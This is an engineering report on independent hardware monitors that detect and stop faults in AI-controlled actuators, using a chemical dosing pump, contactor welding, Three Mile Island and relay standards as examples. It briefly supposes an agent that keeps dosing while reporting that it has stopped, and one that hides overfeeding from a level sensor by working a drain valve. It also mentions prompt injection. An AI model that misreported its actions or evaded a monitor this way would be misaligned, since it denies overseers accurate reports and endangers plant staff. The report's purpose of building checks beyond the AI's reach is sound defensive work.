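# Independent hardware monitors for AI-controlled actuators and the faults they cannot detect

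## What a contactor does and why an AI-controlled actuator needs a separate monitor

An independent hardware monitor measures a machine's physical state and can stop the machine, both without relying on the computer that runs it. This report covers machines run by an AI system. The AI controller is that system together with the ordinary computers and control software it acts through. It commands an actuator, which is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a pump, motor, heater or valve.

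AI systems now control much equipment of this kind. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reviews uses in robotics, manufacturing, infrastructure, laboratory experiments and everyday services. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) can run process-plant tasks such as reactor operation and crystallisation on their own. Language models have mostly been used further from the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, places predictive models in the layers from the sensors up to site supervision, and language models typically in the business network above them.

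Research in 2026 brings language models closer to controlling physical equipment such as pumps. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that plans how a plant should recover from a fault. An external validator checks each proposal before any actuator moves. In the *PLCBench* benchmark (2026), the agents under test work directly on industrial controllers.

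Whatever issues the commands, the last component before a motor that only runs or stops is usually an electromagnetic switch. Most of the faults that can turn a correct command into a wrong result occur in this switch.

### How a small current switches a large one

A computer output can deliver a small current at a low voltage, often 24 volts, but a motor or heater needs far more. The output therefore controls a relay, which is a switch moved by an electromagnet. A contactor is a large relay built to carry the current of a motor or heater.

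A contactor contains a coil of copper wire, a movable piece of iron (the armature, or plunger), a spring, and pairs of metal contacts. Current in the coil creates a magnetic field that pulls the armature against the force of the spring, and the armature carries the moving contacts with it. When the current stops, the field disappears and the spring pushes the armature and contacts back. The university textbook chapter *Contactors and Relays* gives a worked example in which a coil current of about 76 milliamps is enough to pull in the armature and switch a 20-amp load, which is about 260 times the coil current.

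A make contact, also called "normally open", is open when the coil has no power and closes when the coil is powered. A break contact, or "normally closed", does the opposite. "Normally" refers to the unpowered state of the coil, not to the machine's usual operation, so a pump that runs 23 hours a day still gets its current through a normally open contact.

A contactor's coil circuit and load circuit are linked only mechanically, so in an ordinary installation the coil wiring carries no signal back to the controller to show whether the contacts moved. The coil voltage is also a poor guide to their position. *Contactors and Relays* gives typical figures of about 80% of the rated voltage for the armature to pull in and about 20% for it to drop out, or roughly 19 volts and 5 volts for a 24-volt coil. Between those voltages the contactor stays in whichever state it was already in, so it could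 be open or closed when the coil reads 12 volts.

### Why contacts weld

Contacts that look flat touch only at scattered microscopic points, and all the current passes through those points. As the contacts come together, an arc forms and vaporises some of the metal. They also bounce, so the arc strikes several times in quick succession. A motor makes this worse because it draws a surge of current as it starts. Large parts of the contact surface can melt, and the contacts weld when the melted metal solidifies while they are pressed together.

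Manufacturers' lists of the causes of contact welding overlap. Omron's *What Causes Contact Welding And What Can Be Done About It?* lists overload, starting surges above the rating, switching too often and constant vibration. Sprecher + Schuh's *Welded Contacts* (2014) adds short circuits, the end of the contacts' electrical life, and a weak control supply. A weak supply is easy to miss because a starting motor can briefly pull down the voltage that also feeds the coil, and a voltmeter reading taken before or after the start doesn't show the dip. The company finds that welding happens most often during the first set-up of a control system.

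It also names incorrect programming of the industrial controller. Erratic on-off signals cycle the contactor and heat the contact tips, which then tack-weld the next time they close. An AI controller's pattern of commands can therefore wear out the switch even when each command is harmless on its own. Sprecher + Schuh suggest looking closely at anything that switches more than once a minute, though they say most small contactors can tolerate more. *Contactors and Relays* gives the usual minimum electrical life of power relays as 100,000 operations under rated load, compared with more than a million for the mechanism alone. An AI controller that learned to dose in short pulses, one a minute around the clock, would use up 100,000 operations in about ten weeks. A lightly loaded contact would last longer, but a reward for steady reactor temperature does not penalize contactor wear.

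When a contact has welded, every step of the stop sequence works except the last. The controller removes its output, the coil loses current, the field collapses and the spring pulls, but the weld holds and the load keeps running. Some welds are weak enough to break again. The textbook describes random tack welds, typical of relays whose coil circuit slows the armature's release, that break if someone operates the relay again or merely jars it. A contactor can therefore stick and later pass inspection.

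A contactor can fail closed because its main contacts can weld together, and Sprecher + Schuh calls the assumption that contactors fail open "in error". The more expensive safety contactors can weld too, but they have an auxiliary contact mechanically linked to the main contacts, which reveals the weld.

### Stopping by removing energy

A machine's safe state is the condition in which the hazard is absent. For many machines that means power off, and the standard way to reach it is to let the machine run only while a coil has power. MSHA, the US mine safety agency, describes a mine hoist in which a chain of safety contacts in series keeps a relay energised, and the relay keeps the main contactor closed. If any contact opens, the motor loses power and the brakes set. The hoist needs brakes because a hanging load can move even when the power is off.

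A contactor's power contacts are make contacts so that a broken wire stops the machine. As IDEC's *What is a force-guided relay?* explains, the break removes the coil's voltage, just as a stop command does.

Cutting the power does not always make a system safe. Miskiewicz's *Fail‑Safe Motor Circuits* distinguishes the normal state (the device at rest), the safe state (whatever reduces the risk in a given hazard analysis) and fail-safe behaviour (the circuit's tendency to move towards the safe state when something breaks). A drainage pump or a ventilation fan may need to keep running when its controller stops sending signals. In a chemical reactor, the feed pump may need to stop while the coolant pump keeps running.

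Loss of the 24-volt supply, a broken wire between controller and coil, and a burnt-out coil all open the contactor because each removes power from the coil. Removing power does not help if the contactor physically cannot open. NOPSEMA's *Lifeboat (TEMPSC) Davit Winch Motor Brake Failure* (2021), a safety alert from the Australian offshore regulator, describes such a case. A crew installed a defective starter module for a lifeboat winch with its main contactor forced into the energised position. The winch had an interlock, a limit switch meant to stop the motor at the end of its travel, but it acted through the stuck contactor and so could not stop the motor. The motor drove against its own brakes until they failed, and the boat fell to the splash zone. The boat was severely damaged during attempts to recover it, when the winch ropes parted and it struck the platform.

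### The dosing pump

The rest of this report uses the example of a reactor that makes a chemical by a reaction that gives off heat. A dosing pump feeds in one of the ingredients, and a cooling jacket carries the heat away. If the pump feeds the ingredient in too fast for the jacket to remove the heat, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. This is called a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel, so the safe state for the pump is off.

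An AI agent decides when the pump runs, but it can act on it only by changing a variable in a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that connects software to machinery. In a short, repeating cycle, the PLC reads the sensors, runs its logic, and updates its outputs. One of those outputs feeds the coil of a single contactor, K1, whose make contacts carry the motor current.

Three things can now differ:

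- The commanded state is what the AI controller has told the pump to do.
- The reported state is what the software shows, to a person or to the agent itself.
- The actual state is what the pump is doing.

In a simple installation, the reported state is just the commanded state. The screen reads STOPPED only because the PLC has switched its output off. Miskiewicz describes a drain pump that showed this problem during commissioning. When the control power dipped briefly, one phase of the contactor appeared to hang, and the motor kept humming while the screen read STOPPED. An AI agent reading the same PLC variable would be no better informed than the operators. *PLCBench* makes the same distinction in research. It logs what an agent does to the PLC separately from what happens in the process, because changing a variable does not necessarily change the flow.

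For the dosing pump, at a moment when it ought to be off, the combinations that matter look like this:

| What has happened | Commanded | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Off | Off | Off |
| K1 has welded | Off | Off | Running |
| The agent has misjudged the dose | On | On | Running |
| The report is false | On | Off | Running |

The reactor is in the same danger in the last three rows, but the evidence that would reveal the danger and the case for a monitor are different in each.

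### When the hardware fails

With K1 welded, the agent has done everything right. Contactors welded before AI controlled them, and a human operator would be in the same position. AI control adds the chance that the error compounds. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI systems, points out that unexpected motion changes the next observations, so the effects of a hardware fault can grow with each decision. In the reactor, the agent would see the temperature climbing while its own record showed the feed as off. It would probably start looking for a cooling fault while the extra feed continued.

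The survey's list of actuator failures covers motor drives that deliver too much speed, torque or current; servo systems (motors that follow a position or speed signal) that overload or become unstable; and brakes, grippers and joint locks that fail through wear, wiring faults, power loss or heat. The survey excludes the mechanical reliability of robot hardware. That is reasonable for a survey of AI safety, but designers have to look in relay textbooks and manufacturers' notes for the failure in the second row of the table.

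A welded K1 calls for a reading that follows the contacts, or something further downstream, instead of the command.

### When the AI errs

In the third row, all the readings agree. K1 is closed because the agent closed it, and the screen is accurate, but the pump is overfilling the reactor. A monitor that only compared the command with the position of the contacts would not detect the problem.

Such errors can occur without any unusual failure. CISA and its partner agencies list model drift as a known risk: a model loses accuracy when its input differs from its training data, and a change in the production process can be enough to cause this. If the plant switches to a more concentrated ingredient, for example, run times that used to be right will be too long, even though nothing in the pump circuit has changed.

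Vyas and colleagues put a validator between proposal and actuation to address this problem, and a good one should catch many bad doses. But it checks only the proposal, so it would pass a correct "stop" that K1 then fails to carry out. Hardware can help with misjudged doses only if it enforces its own limit, such as a maximum run time or temperature, regardless of what the agent commands.

### When the reports cannot be trusted

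The fourth row has several possible causes. One is a plain fault, such as a frozen sensor value or a lost connection that leaves an old "off" on the screen. Another is manipulation. CISA's guidance warns that someone who tampers with an AI system's data, model or software can bypass functional safety measures, and it names prompt injection, in which text planted in the model's input redirects its behaviour. Finally, an agent trained to keep output high might go on dosing and report that it had stopped. It is hard to say how likely that is for any particular agent, but the designer of a pump monitor doesn't need to know, because a reading taken from the pump circuit by equipment outside the AI controller's reach works equally well against all of these causes.

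Operators provide only limited protection against the agent's errors. CISA also lists overreliance as a risk, because people who rely too heavily on an AI system can miss safety-critical information that the system missed, and can lose the skill of running the plant without it. If operators see the pump only through the agent's summary, they have no separate evidence to check the summary against.

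Feng and colleagues call for safety-related stopping functions to keep working even when someone has compromised the main controller. The monitor therefore cannot rely on K1 to stop the dosing pump, because the AI controller commands K1 and K1 may be the part that has stuck. The monitor needs a second contactor, K2, in the same supply line, with a coil circuit that the AI controller cannot energise.

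## Choosing where to take the reading between the command and its physical effect

K2 can stop the dosing pump, but the monitor also needs a reading that shows when to open it, and there are many places to take one. A decision by the AI agent passes through nine links before it changes anything in the reactor:

1. Software command: the agent sets the PLC variable for "run" or "stop".
2. Controller output: the PLC switches its output terminal on or off.
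3. Coil voltage: 24 volts appears across K1's coil, or disappears.
4. Armature: the magnet pulls it in, or the spring pushes it back.
5. Main contacts: they close or open the motor circuit.
6. Motor current: the motor draws power, or stops drawing it.
7. Shaft: the motor turns the pump.
8. Flow: liquid moves along the dosing line.
9. Reactor level: the contents rise as the ingredient arrives.

Any link between the command and its physical effect can work correctly while the next one fails, so a reading is good evidence about the point where the sensor is but weak evidence about anything further down. For example, a voltmeter on K1's coil can show that a stop command arrived even though a welded contact is keeping the pump running.

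Readings far down the chain, by contrast, can miss faults closer to the command. Suppose K1 has welded and the monitor has opened K2. The pump has stopped, and motor current and flow are both zero, but neither reading shows that K1 is stuck and that the next stop will depend on K2 alone. Although a flow reading detects the hazard itself, the monitor can use a contact reading to detect that one layer of protection has failed while the other still works.

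### Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a reading taken too early in the chain is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The reactor had a relief valve at the top of its pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The valve opened as it should when the pressure rose that morning, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped.

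A control room light that was supposed to show the operators what the valve was doing followed the electrical signal to the valve's solenoid (the electromagnet that works it), which corresponds to the third link in the dosing pump's chain. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They did not heed other indications, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

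This mistaken belief influenced the operators' decision to cut back the extra water that emergency pumps had automatically started injecting. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and feared that the system was filling up completely. Water no longer covered part of the core, which suffered severe damage. The light was one of several causes. The commission also blamed deficient training and a series of wrong decisions for turning "a minor incident" into the accident.

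According to the President's Commission, the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the utility installed the light afterwards. So the utility knew the valve could stick open, but the light it added in response could not detect this fault.

Better evidence was available further down the chain. The valve's discharge pipe was hot, but the operators attributed this partly to leakage they already knew about. Known leakage like this can make a working downstream sensor useless in practice. Discrepancies were also hard to notice in the control room, which a shift supervisor testified had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

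The plant also had a second way to stop the leak, a block valve in the same line as the relief valve, much as K2 is in the same supply line as K1. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the leak would continue unless someone closed the block valve. For over two hours the operators could have stopped the leak by closing it, but the panel light gave them no reason to do so.

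### From the signal to the valve, and from the valve to the flow

US regulators responded by moving the reading closer to the physical effect. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956, since amended), the part of the federal code that covers reactors, requires applicants for new reactor designs to provide "direct indication of relief and safety valve position" in the control room. A light driven by the signal to close the valve would not satisfy this requirement.

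Direct indication usually means a switch on the valve's stem, the rod that moves the disc in and out of the flow. This is much better than reading the solenoid, but the stem can separate from the disc. The switch then indicates a closed valve because the stem is in the closed position, even though the disc is not. A notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1984) described reduced flow at the Kewaunee plant from this cause. The fault was still occurring decades later. At a 2017 meeting with industry, NRC staff discussed the failure that February of a valve in an emergency cooling system at the LaSalle plant. A warning notice covered that failure and six related events.

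The nuclear industry's test code has long required plants to observe valves with remote indicators locally at least once every two years, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The federal code now also requires plants that test valve position under recent editions of the test code to supplement the indicating lights with other evidence, such as flow meters. The federal code allows an alternative approach for valves whose stem and disc are not susceptible to separation, which seems sensible because the extra reading is meant to catch that fault.

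Switching to flow sensors brings its own maintenance problem. The 1984 notice refers to an earlier one that recommended calibrating certain flow sensors at each refuelling outage and checking their alarm setting monthly. The earlier notice recommended this because no surveillance requirement had existed for those sensors, so a plant could have had the right sensor in the right place with no evidence that it still worked.

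### Faults that remain when the contact has opened

Now suppose that K1 has opened properly and a reliable sensor confirms it. The reactor may still be in danger.

Electricity can reach the motor by a second path. An electrician may have left a temporary jumper across K1 after a repair, or the installation may have a bypass switch for running the pump by hand. A current sensor on the motor cable detects current from either path if it sits after the point where they join. K2 can interrupt both paths only if it also sits after that point.

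Current sensors mostly fail by reading too low. A broken signal wire can look the same as a stopped motor. A single sensor on a three-phase motor can also miss a fault in the contacts. If two of the three contacts weld, current flows in those two phases but not in the third, so a sensor on the third phase would read zero while the motor hummed or kept turning. Sensors on any two phases would detect this fault, because at least one of the two welded phases would have a sensor.

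Liquid can also siphon through a stopped dosing pump if the level in the supply tank is higher than the outlet at the reactor, or if the reactor is under vacuum. Many dosing pumps have a one-way valve on each side of the pumping chamber, but both valves open towards the reactor, so they do not block this flow. A spring-loaded anti-siphon valve blocks it, but grit can hold the valve open. The electrical readings would then correctly show that nothing is driving the pump, but they would not show that liquid is still flowing into the reactor.

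A flow meter in the dosing line is the natural sensor for detecting siphoning, but many meters suppress very small readings to avoid reporting noise as flow. A meter with a range of 50 litres an hour that treats anything below 2% of its range as zero would miss a siphon of just under 1 litre an hour. Over an eight-hour night, that siphon could add nearly 8 litres, as much as a pump rated at 10 litres an hour delivers in about 48 minutes. Bubbles, deposits or a jammed rotor can also make a meter read wrongly, depending on its type.

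Weighing the supply tank catches the slow siphon because the loss accumulates. A scale helps little with a sudden overdose, though, and it can drift or pick up forces from attached pipes. Topping up the tank would also hide the loss unless the monitor accounted for refills.

A shut-off valve in the line can stick or leak. In February 1995, operators at the LaSalle nuclear plant could not close two of the main steam isolation valves from the control room. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-53* (1995) attributes such failures to sticking solenoid pilot valves, the small electrically operated valves that direct air to the large ones. A position switch on the main valve's stem would have shown the problem, which a voltmeter on the solenoid would not have detected.

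Position switches fail too. An event report in the NRC's files describes a magnetic switch assembly that worked loose on a valve stem and rotated out of line, so the plant lost its indication of the valve's position. That failure was noticeable. A loose switch that stayed in its "closed" state would be worse, because it would still indicate that the valve was closed after it had opened.

A position switch cannot detect a slight leak past a closed disc, and some valves have no external stem to mount a switch on. After Three Mile Island, the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) investigated detecting the flow by sound instead. EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980) describes sensors on the outside of a valve or pipe that pick up the sound of fluid passing through. They can be installed without cutting into the pipe, but background noise can mask or imitate the sound,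 and thick metal can interfere with it. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of the Pilgrim plant, where a valve body about 100 millimetres thick could impede the measurement.

A broken coupling, by contrast, usually stops the feed pump from delivering anything while its motor keeps turning, so the reactor receives too little ingredient. But the same break is dangerous in the pump that circulates coolant through the jacket, because no heat leaves the reactor even though the contactor is closed and the motor draws current. The current falls when the load disappears, but an unloaded induction motor still draws a considerable share of its normal current, so the drop may be hard to detect on a small pump.

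A rotation sensor on the pump's side of the coupling shows more clearly whether the pump is turning. A common type counts pulses as a metal target on the shaft passes. If the target falls off, the sensor reports a stopped shaft even when the shaft is turning. This fault is safe on the coolant pump, where it causes a false alarm, but dangerous on the feed pump, where it wrongly confirms that the pump has stopped.

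Other hazards come from energy already past the switch when it opens. Some dosing lines have a pulsation damper, a small gas-filled vessel that smooths the pump's strokes, and it can keep pushing liquid into the reactor after the motor stops. A pressure sensor would show this unless a blockage in its connection had trapped an old pressure. A heater stays hot after its contactor opens, and a temperature probe that has come loose from the hot surface will read too low. Transistor drives contain capacitors that hold a dangerous charge after disconnection. A voltage tester can detect the charge, but it reads zero if a test lead is broken, so electricians check the tester on a known live source before and after using it.

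Unreacted ingredient in the reactor stores energy. If the pump fed the ingredient in faster than the reaction consumed it, stopping the feed would not immediately stop the release of heat. The important reading here is temperature, but it lags because the probe normally sits in a metal sleeve that takes time to warm, and a layer of deposit on the sleeve adds to the delay.

On a hoist with a failed brake, the load can descend with every contactor open and no motor current. A position encoder on the rope drum will show the movement. An encoder on the motor shaft is less useful because it could miss the descent if a gear broke between the motor and the drum. Either encoder can slip on its shaft and show no movement.

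A draft revision of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists removing energy as a basic safety principle, except where losing energy creates the hazard, such as when a clamp lets go of a workpiece. It also notes that a machine may need special equipment to release stored energy.

Many of these sensors can fail in a way that looks like the safe state, with a reading of no current, flow, pulses or movement. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a signal that never falls to zero in normal use. In the common 4–20 milliamp arrangement, a working sensor sends 4 milliamps to mean "no flow", and a broken wire gives 0 milliamps. This detects a broken wire but not a jammed rotor. To detect a jammed rotor, the monitor can check that the flow reading rises every time the pump runs in ordinary operation. If the reading stays at zero during a commanded dose, the monitor can flag the fault before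 anyone relies on the meter to confirm a stop.

### Comparing the measuring points

The table below assumes that each sensor connects directly to the monitor, except in the first row, which uses only software. The response times are rough figures for a small pump, and a particular sensor could be much faster or slower.

| Measuring point | What it establishes | What it misses | Response | Can the AI controller influence it? |
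|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC variable | What the software requested | Every hardware fault | Milliseconds | Yes, by writing to it |
| Coil voltage | The command reached the coil | Stuck armature, welded contacts and all later faults | Milliseconds | Yes, the reading largely repeats the command |
| Armature position | The moving part of K1 returned | A main contact that stayed shut, depending on the design | Tens of milliseconds | Only by switching K1 |
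| Main contacts | K1 has opened the motor circuit | Second supply path, siphon and other later faults | Tens of milliseconds | Only by switching K1 |
| Motor current | Whether the motor is drawing power | Siphon, broken coupling, falling load | About a tenth of a second | Only by running the motor |
| Pump shaft | Whether the pump is turning | Siphon, leaking valve, worn pump | A tenth of a second to a few seconds | Only by running the pump |
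| Flow near the reactor | Whether ingredient is arriving | Flow below the cut-off, other inlets, unreacted ingredient | One to several seconds | Yes, through any pump or valve on the line |
| Reactor level | Whether the total contents are changing | Which inlet is responsible, any inflow that an outflow balances | Minutes or longer | Yes, through every inlet and outlet it commands |

Reading the main contacts takes the mechanically linked auxiliary contact of a safety contactor, because an ordinary auxiliary contact may follow only the armature.

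Reading as far down the chain as possible measures the effect where the harm occurs, but the table shows two drawbacks, one of which is delay. If the reactor has a cross-section of one square metre, 10 litres an hour raises the level by 10 millimetres an hour, so a level sensor that can distinguish a change of 5 millimetres would take half an hour to detect that the pump had failed to stop.

The other drawback of measuring further down the chain arises when the controller runs more than one actuator. An AI agent that commands the reactor's drain valve as well as the pump can keep feeding while it holds the level steady, so the level reading looks normal. An agent with a level target would do this just to meet the target, without needing any intent to deceive. Each step down the chain brings the measurement closer to the hazard, but also lets more of the agent's other equipment affect the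 reading. Even a designer who cares only about what reaches the reactor therefore has a reason to measure flow in the dosing line rather than level in the vessel.

Every entry in the last column changes if the signal passes through the PLC before reaching the monitor. A flow reading that the AI controller can overwrite or rescale is a software report, however good the meter is. Protecting against a misjudged dose still requires a separate hardware limit, wherever the sensor is.

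### Why two distant readings are better than two at the same point

A designer with money for two sensors could put both on K1's main contacts. The second sensor would protect against failure of the first, but it would not detect siphons, bypasses or stuck valves, because both sensors monitor only the contacts. Sensors of the same type in the same enclosure are also likely to fail from the same cause, such as vibration, corrosion or a mistake in the installation instructions.

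An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that, out of 100 failed stops, 60 come from welded contacts and 40 from faults further downstream that still allow flow. Suppose also that a contact sensor misses 1 weld in 100, a flow meter misses 1 unwanted flow in 20, and the sensors fail independently.

- Two contact sensors miss practically none of the 60 welds (60 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.006), but they miss all 40 of the other faults.
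- One contact sensor and one flow meter miss about 0.03 of the welds (60 × 0.01 × 0.05) and 2 of the other faults (40 × 0.05).

The total falls from about 40 missed faults to about 2, although the flow meter is five times as likely to miss something as the contact sensor it replaces. The result depends on how many faults lie beyond the contacts. A plant with a supply tank below the reactor and no bypass might have very few, and two contact sensors would then be a more reasonable choice.

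Distant readings also help to locate the fault. When K1 has received a stop command and K2 is still closed, the combinations are:

| K1's contacts | Flow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | None | The pump has stopped |
| Open | Present | Siphon, second supply path or a sensor fault |
| Closed | Present | K1 has welded |
| Closed | None | K1 has welded and the pump is not delivering, or a sensor has failed |

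A motor current reading would distinguish between the two main explanations in the second row, because the motor would draw current from a second supply path but not during a siphon.

Nuclear practice uses distant evidence in a similar way. The operating rules for one US reactor, held by the NRC, allow the plant to keep running after it loses the pressure switches that normally show relief valve position. Operators must then be able to determine the position from the temperature of the valve's discharge and from the water in the torus, the ring-shaped pool that receives the discharge. To detect a core that is short of cooling, the federal code suggests combining water level indicators with temperature sensors inside the core. Because the two instruments measure different quantities, they are less likely to be wrong together.

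Sensors at the same point have the advantage that they should always agree, so a disagreement means that one of them has failed. Sensors at different points can disagree when nothing has failed, most often because flow takes longer to stop than a contact takes to open, so the monitor has to allow a time window for them to agree. If the window is too short, the monitor will trip on normal stops, and staff may bypass it after too many false trips. A five-second window would let about 14 millilitres through at 10 litres an hour. Most reactors of this size could presumably tolerate that, but the designer has to check it against the chemistry.

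The monitor should also make the comparison automatically. At Three Mile Island, people under pressure explained away the evidence from farther downstream. If a monitor finds flow after the allowed time has passed, it should act without waiting for an operator or an AI agent to decide which reading to believe.

For the dosing pump, this suggests taking one reading at K1's main contacts and another of flow close to the reactor. Opening K2 would stop the pump if K1 had welded shut, but it would not stop a siphon. The monitor therefore also needs a spring-closed shut-off valve in the dosing line, unless the plant's layout rules out siphoning.

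## Making the reading follow the switch with mechanically linked contacts

K1's main contacts carry the motor current, so designers usually connect the monitor to an auxiliary contact instead. This is a small extra contact on the same contactor that switches only a signal. The method works as long as the auxiliary contact moves with the main contacts, but in an ordinary contactor it may not if a main contact has welded.

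The usual choice is an auxiliary break contact, which is closed when K1 is at rest. The monitor sends a small current through it and treats K1 as open if the current returns. A broken wire, a loose terminal or dirt on the contact stops the current, so the monitor treats K1 as still closed. That may reduce production, but it doesn't endanger the reactor. With an auxiliary make contact, a broken wire would lead the monitor to treat K1 as open even if it were closed.

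### How an ordinary auxiliary contact gives a false "off"

Since manufacturers began to build contactors as modular systems, it has not been safe to assume that the auxiliary and main contacts are always in the same position, as Esser explains in *Standard Compliant and Functionally Safe Engineering Design with Mechanical Auxiliary Contacts*, a paper for the contactor manufacturer Moeller. The two kinds of contact no longer share one mechanism. They need different gaps and forces and travel different distances, and springs take up the difference. Some of the parts between a main contact and its auxiliary contact can therefore bend or slide.

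A hypothetical contactor shows how this leads to a false reading. Its coil moves a plastic carrier 6 millimetres, and the carrier holds the moving half of every contact. The main contacts touch after 4 millimetres, and the last 2 millimetres compress the springs that press them together. The auxiliary break contact opens when the carrier has moved 3.5 millimetres and closes at the same point on the way back, so in normal use it is never closed at the same time as the main contacts.

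Now suppose that one main contact has welded and the AI agent commands a stop:

1. The coil loses its current, and the return spring starts to push the carrier back from 6 millimetres.
2. Over the first 2 millimetres the contact springs relax. The main contacts are still touching, as they would be in a healthy contactor.
3. At 4 millimetres the carrier starts to pull the main contacts apart, but the weld holds.
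4. The carrier doesn't stop dead. It tilts around the welded contact, the plastic bends a little, and the end that drives the auxiliary contact goes on to 3 millimetres.
5. The auxiliary contact passes its changeover point at 3.5 millimetres and closes. The monitor reads "off" while the pump is still running.

One extra millimetre of movement was enough, and some designs allow much more. *Mirror contacts*, from the railway contactor manufacturer Schaltbau, describes auxiliary switches worked by a plunger fixed to the armature. When the main contacts fuse, the armature still moves back towards its rest position and takes the plunger with it. Schaltbau considers false reports inherent in this design and advises against it.

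Small relays have a similar weakness. Their contacts often sit on thin metal leaf springs, and one moving part pushes all the springs. If a make contact welds, its spring bends while the moving part returns to rest and lets the break contact close.

### What the link changes

Mechanically linked contacts are make and break contacts joined so that one kind cannot close while any contact of the other kind is closed. Manufacturers also call them force-guided or positively driven contacts. If a main contact welds, the link keeps the auxiliary contact from switching back as well. The link does not prevent welding, break a weld, or stop the pump.

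The invented contactor needs two changes to do this. The parts between the contacts have to be stiff enough to limit the extra movement, say to the same 1 millimetre, under any load the return spring can apply. The auxiliary contact also has to change over much earlier on the way in, for example at 1.5 millimetres. If a main contact welds, the carrier then stops at 3 millimetres, and the auxiliary contact stays open by about 1.5 millimetres.

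The break contact that provides the reading can also weld, and the reading could then stay "off" after the pump has started. In a relay with linked contacts, the welded break contact holds the moving part back, so the make contacts cannot close and the load never starts. On a contactor, the link normally works only one way, from the main contacts to the auxiliary contact, and an auxiliary contact linked this way is called a mirror contact.

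Siemens' *Positively driven contact elements of contactor relays and mirror contacts* (2020) explains most of these cases with diagrams. The table below adds a welded mirror contact, which Siemens leaves out. In the table, "Load" means the make contact that carries the load, and the reading comes from the break contact.

| Situation | No link | Relay with linked contacts | Contactor with mirror contact |
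|---|---|---|---|
| Coil off, no fault | Load open, reads "off" | Load open, reads "off" | Load open, reads "off" |
| Coil on, no fault | Load closed, reads "not off" | Load closed, reads "not off" | Load closed, reads "not off" |
| Make contact welded, coil switched off | Load closed, may read "off" | Load closed, reads "not off" | Load closed, reads "not off" |
| Break contact welded, coil switched on | Load may close, reads "off" | Load stays open, reads "off" | Load may close, reads "off" |

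The third row shows the failure of K1 that the monitor has to detect, and either kind of link lets the monitor detect it. In the bottom row, the relay is safe because its load cannot start, but the contactor may run the pump while the reading is "off".

### The standard for relays

*Electromechanical elementary relays* (IEC 61810-3, 2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, contains the rules for relays. It defines a relay with mechanically linked contacts as one with at least one make contact and one break contact, and with mechanical measures that prevent any make contact and any break contact from being closed at the same time. This must remain true throughout the relay's life and under reasonably foreseeable failures, including worn or broken parts.

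In a type A relay, all the contacts are mechanically linked. A type B relay also has unlinked contacts, which the manufacturer must identify. A designer who takes the reading from one of these is using an ordinary auxiliary contact, even though the relay meets the standard.

A changeover contact has one moving contact that swings between two fixed ones. The standard lets either its make side or its break side count as linked, but not both, so a designer can't switch the load with one side and take the reading from the other.

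An open contact must have a gap of more than 0.5 millimetres. In a double-break contact, which interrupts the circuit at two points in series, each gap must exceed 0.3 millimetres. The gaps must stay above these limits for the whole endurance that the manufacturer specifies, even as the contacts wear.

The mechanism must last at least 10 million operations, which would take about 19 years at one dose a minute around the clock. The contacts would wear out far sooner. The mechanism should outlast them because worn contacts are more likely to weld, and the link must still work when they do.

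#### Failure analysis

The manufacturer must analyse how each part involved in the link could fail and what would follow. The analysis has to assume every reasonably foreseeable single fault and consider it together with any fault it directly causes. It also has to cover loose pieces of metal, because a fragment of a broken contact spring could bridge an open contact. The monitor would then receive its current and read "off" even though the link had worked.

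The IEC standard lets a manufacturer leave a fault out of the analysis by documenting why it can be treated as impossible, for example with calculations showing that the part is much stronger than it needs to be. This is called a fault exclusion. The only fault that the standard does not allow manufacturers to exclude is a broken spring. Springs flex at every operation, and the ordinary relay described above depends on them to keep its contacts in step, so a design that needed an intact spring would have little advantage over that relay.

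#### Type tests with contacts stuck shut

A type test checks samples of a design rather than every relay made. For linked contacts, the laboratory sticks a contact shut with solder or glue and checks that the link still works. Solder and glue make the test repeatable, whereas real welds vary in strength.

The joint must not change the thickness of the contact tips by more than 0.02 millimetres, which is 4% of the 0.5-millimetre gap under test. A thicker joint would hold the mechanism in a slightly different position and change that gap.

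The laboratory normally tests each make contact and each break contact on a separate sample, under worst-case conditions. It tests both new relays and relays that have been through the electrical and mechanical endurance tests. The worn samples are more relevant to a pump that has been dosing for years.

#### A second edition in preparation

The 2015 edition copied a 2002 European standard with only editorial changes and updated references, so its technical requirements are more than twenty years old. A revision is under way. BSI, the British standards body, published *Draft BS EN 61810-3 ED2 Electromechanical elementary relays* (2026) on March 17, and the project record for the second edition of IEC's *Electromechanical elementary relays* shows that voting and comments closed on May 8. The 2015 edition applies until the final text is published, so designers should check whether that has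 happened before they specify a part.

### Linked contacts and mirror contacts

Contactor relays, which are built like small contactors but switch only control signals, are covered by IEC 60947-5-1 rather than IEC 61810-3. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (1999), an amendment to IEC 60947-5-1, added Annex L on linked contacts. The annex prohibits make and break contacts from being closed together, in both directions, and expressly does not cover links between auxiliary contacts and main contacts.

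In the amendment's test for a welded break contact, the laboratory solders or glues the contact shut and powers the coil at 110% of its rated voltage, so that the magnet strains the link by pulling harder than usual against the stuck contact. It then applies a 2,500-volt pulse across each make contact. If the pulse does not jump the gap, the gap is at least 0.5 millimetres.

The coil's limited force is also why a push-button cannot have linked contacts under Annex L. A person can push with almost any force, and Esser points out that enough force could bend the contacts until make and break contacts were closed at the same time. Emergency stop buttons instead use contacts with a direct opening action, in which a rigid connection lets the person's push tear a weld apart.

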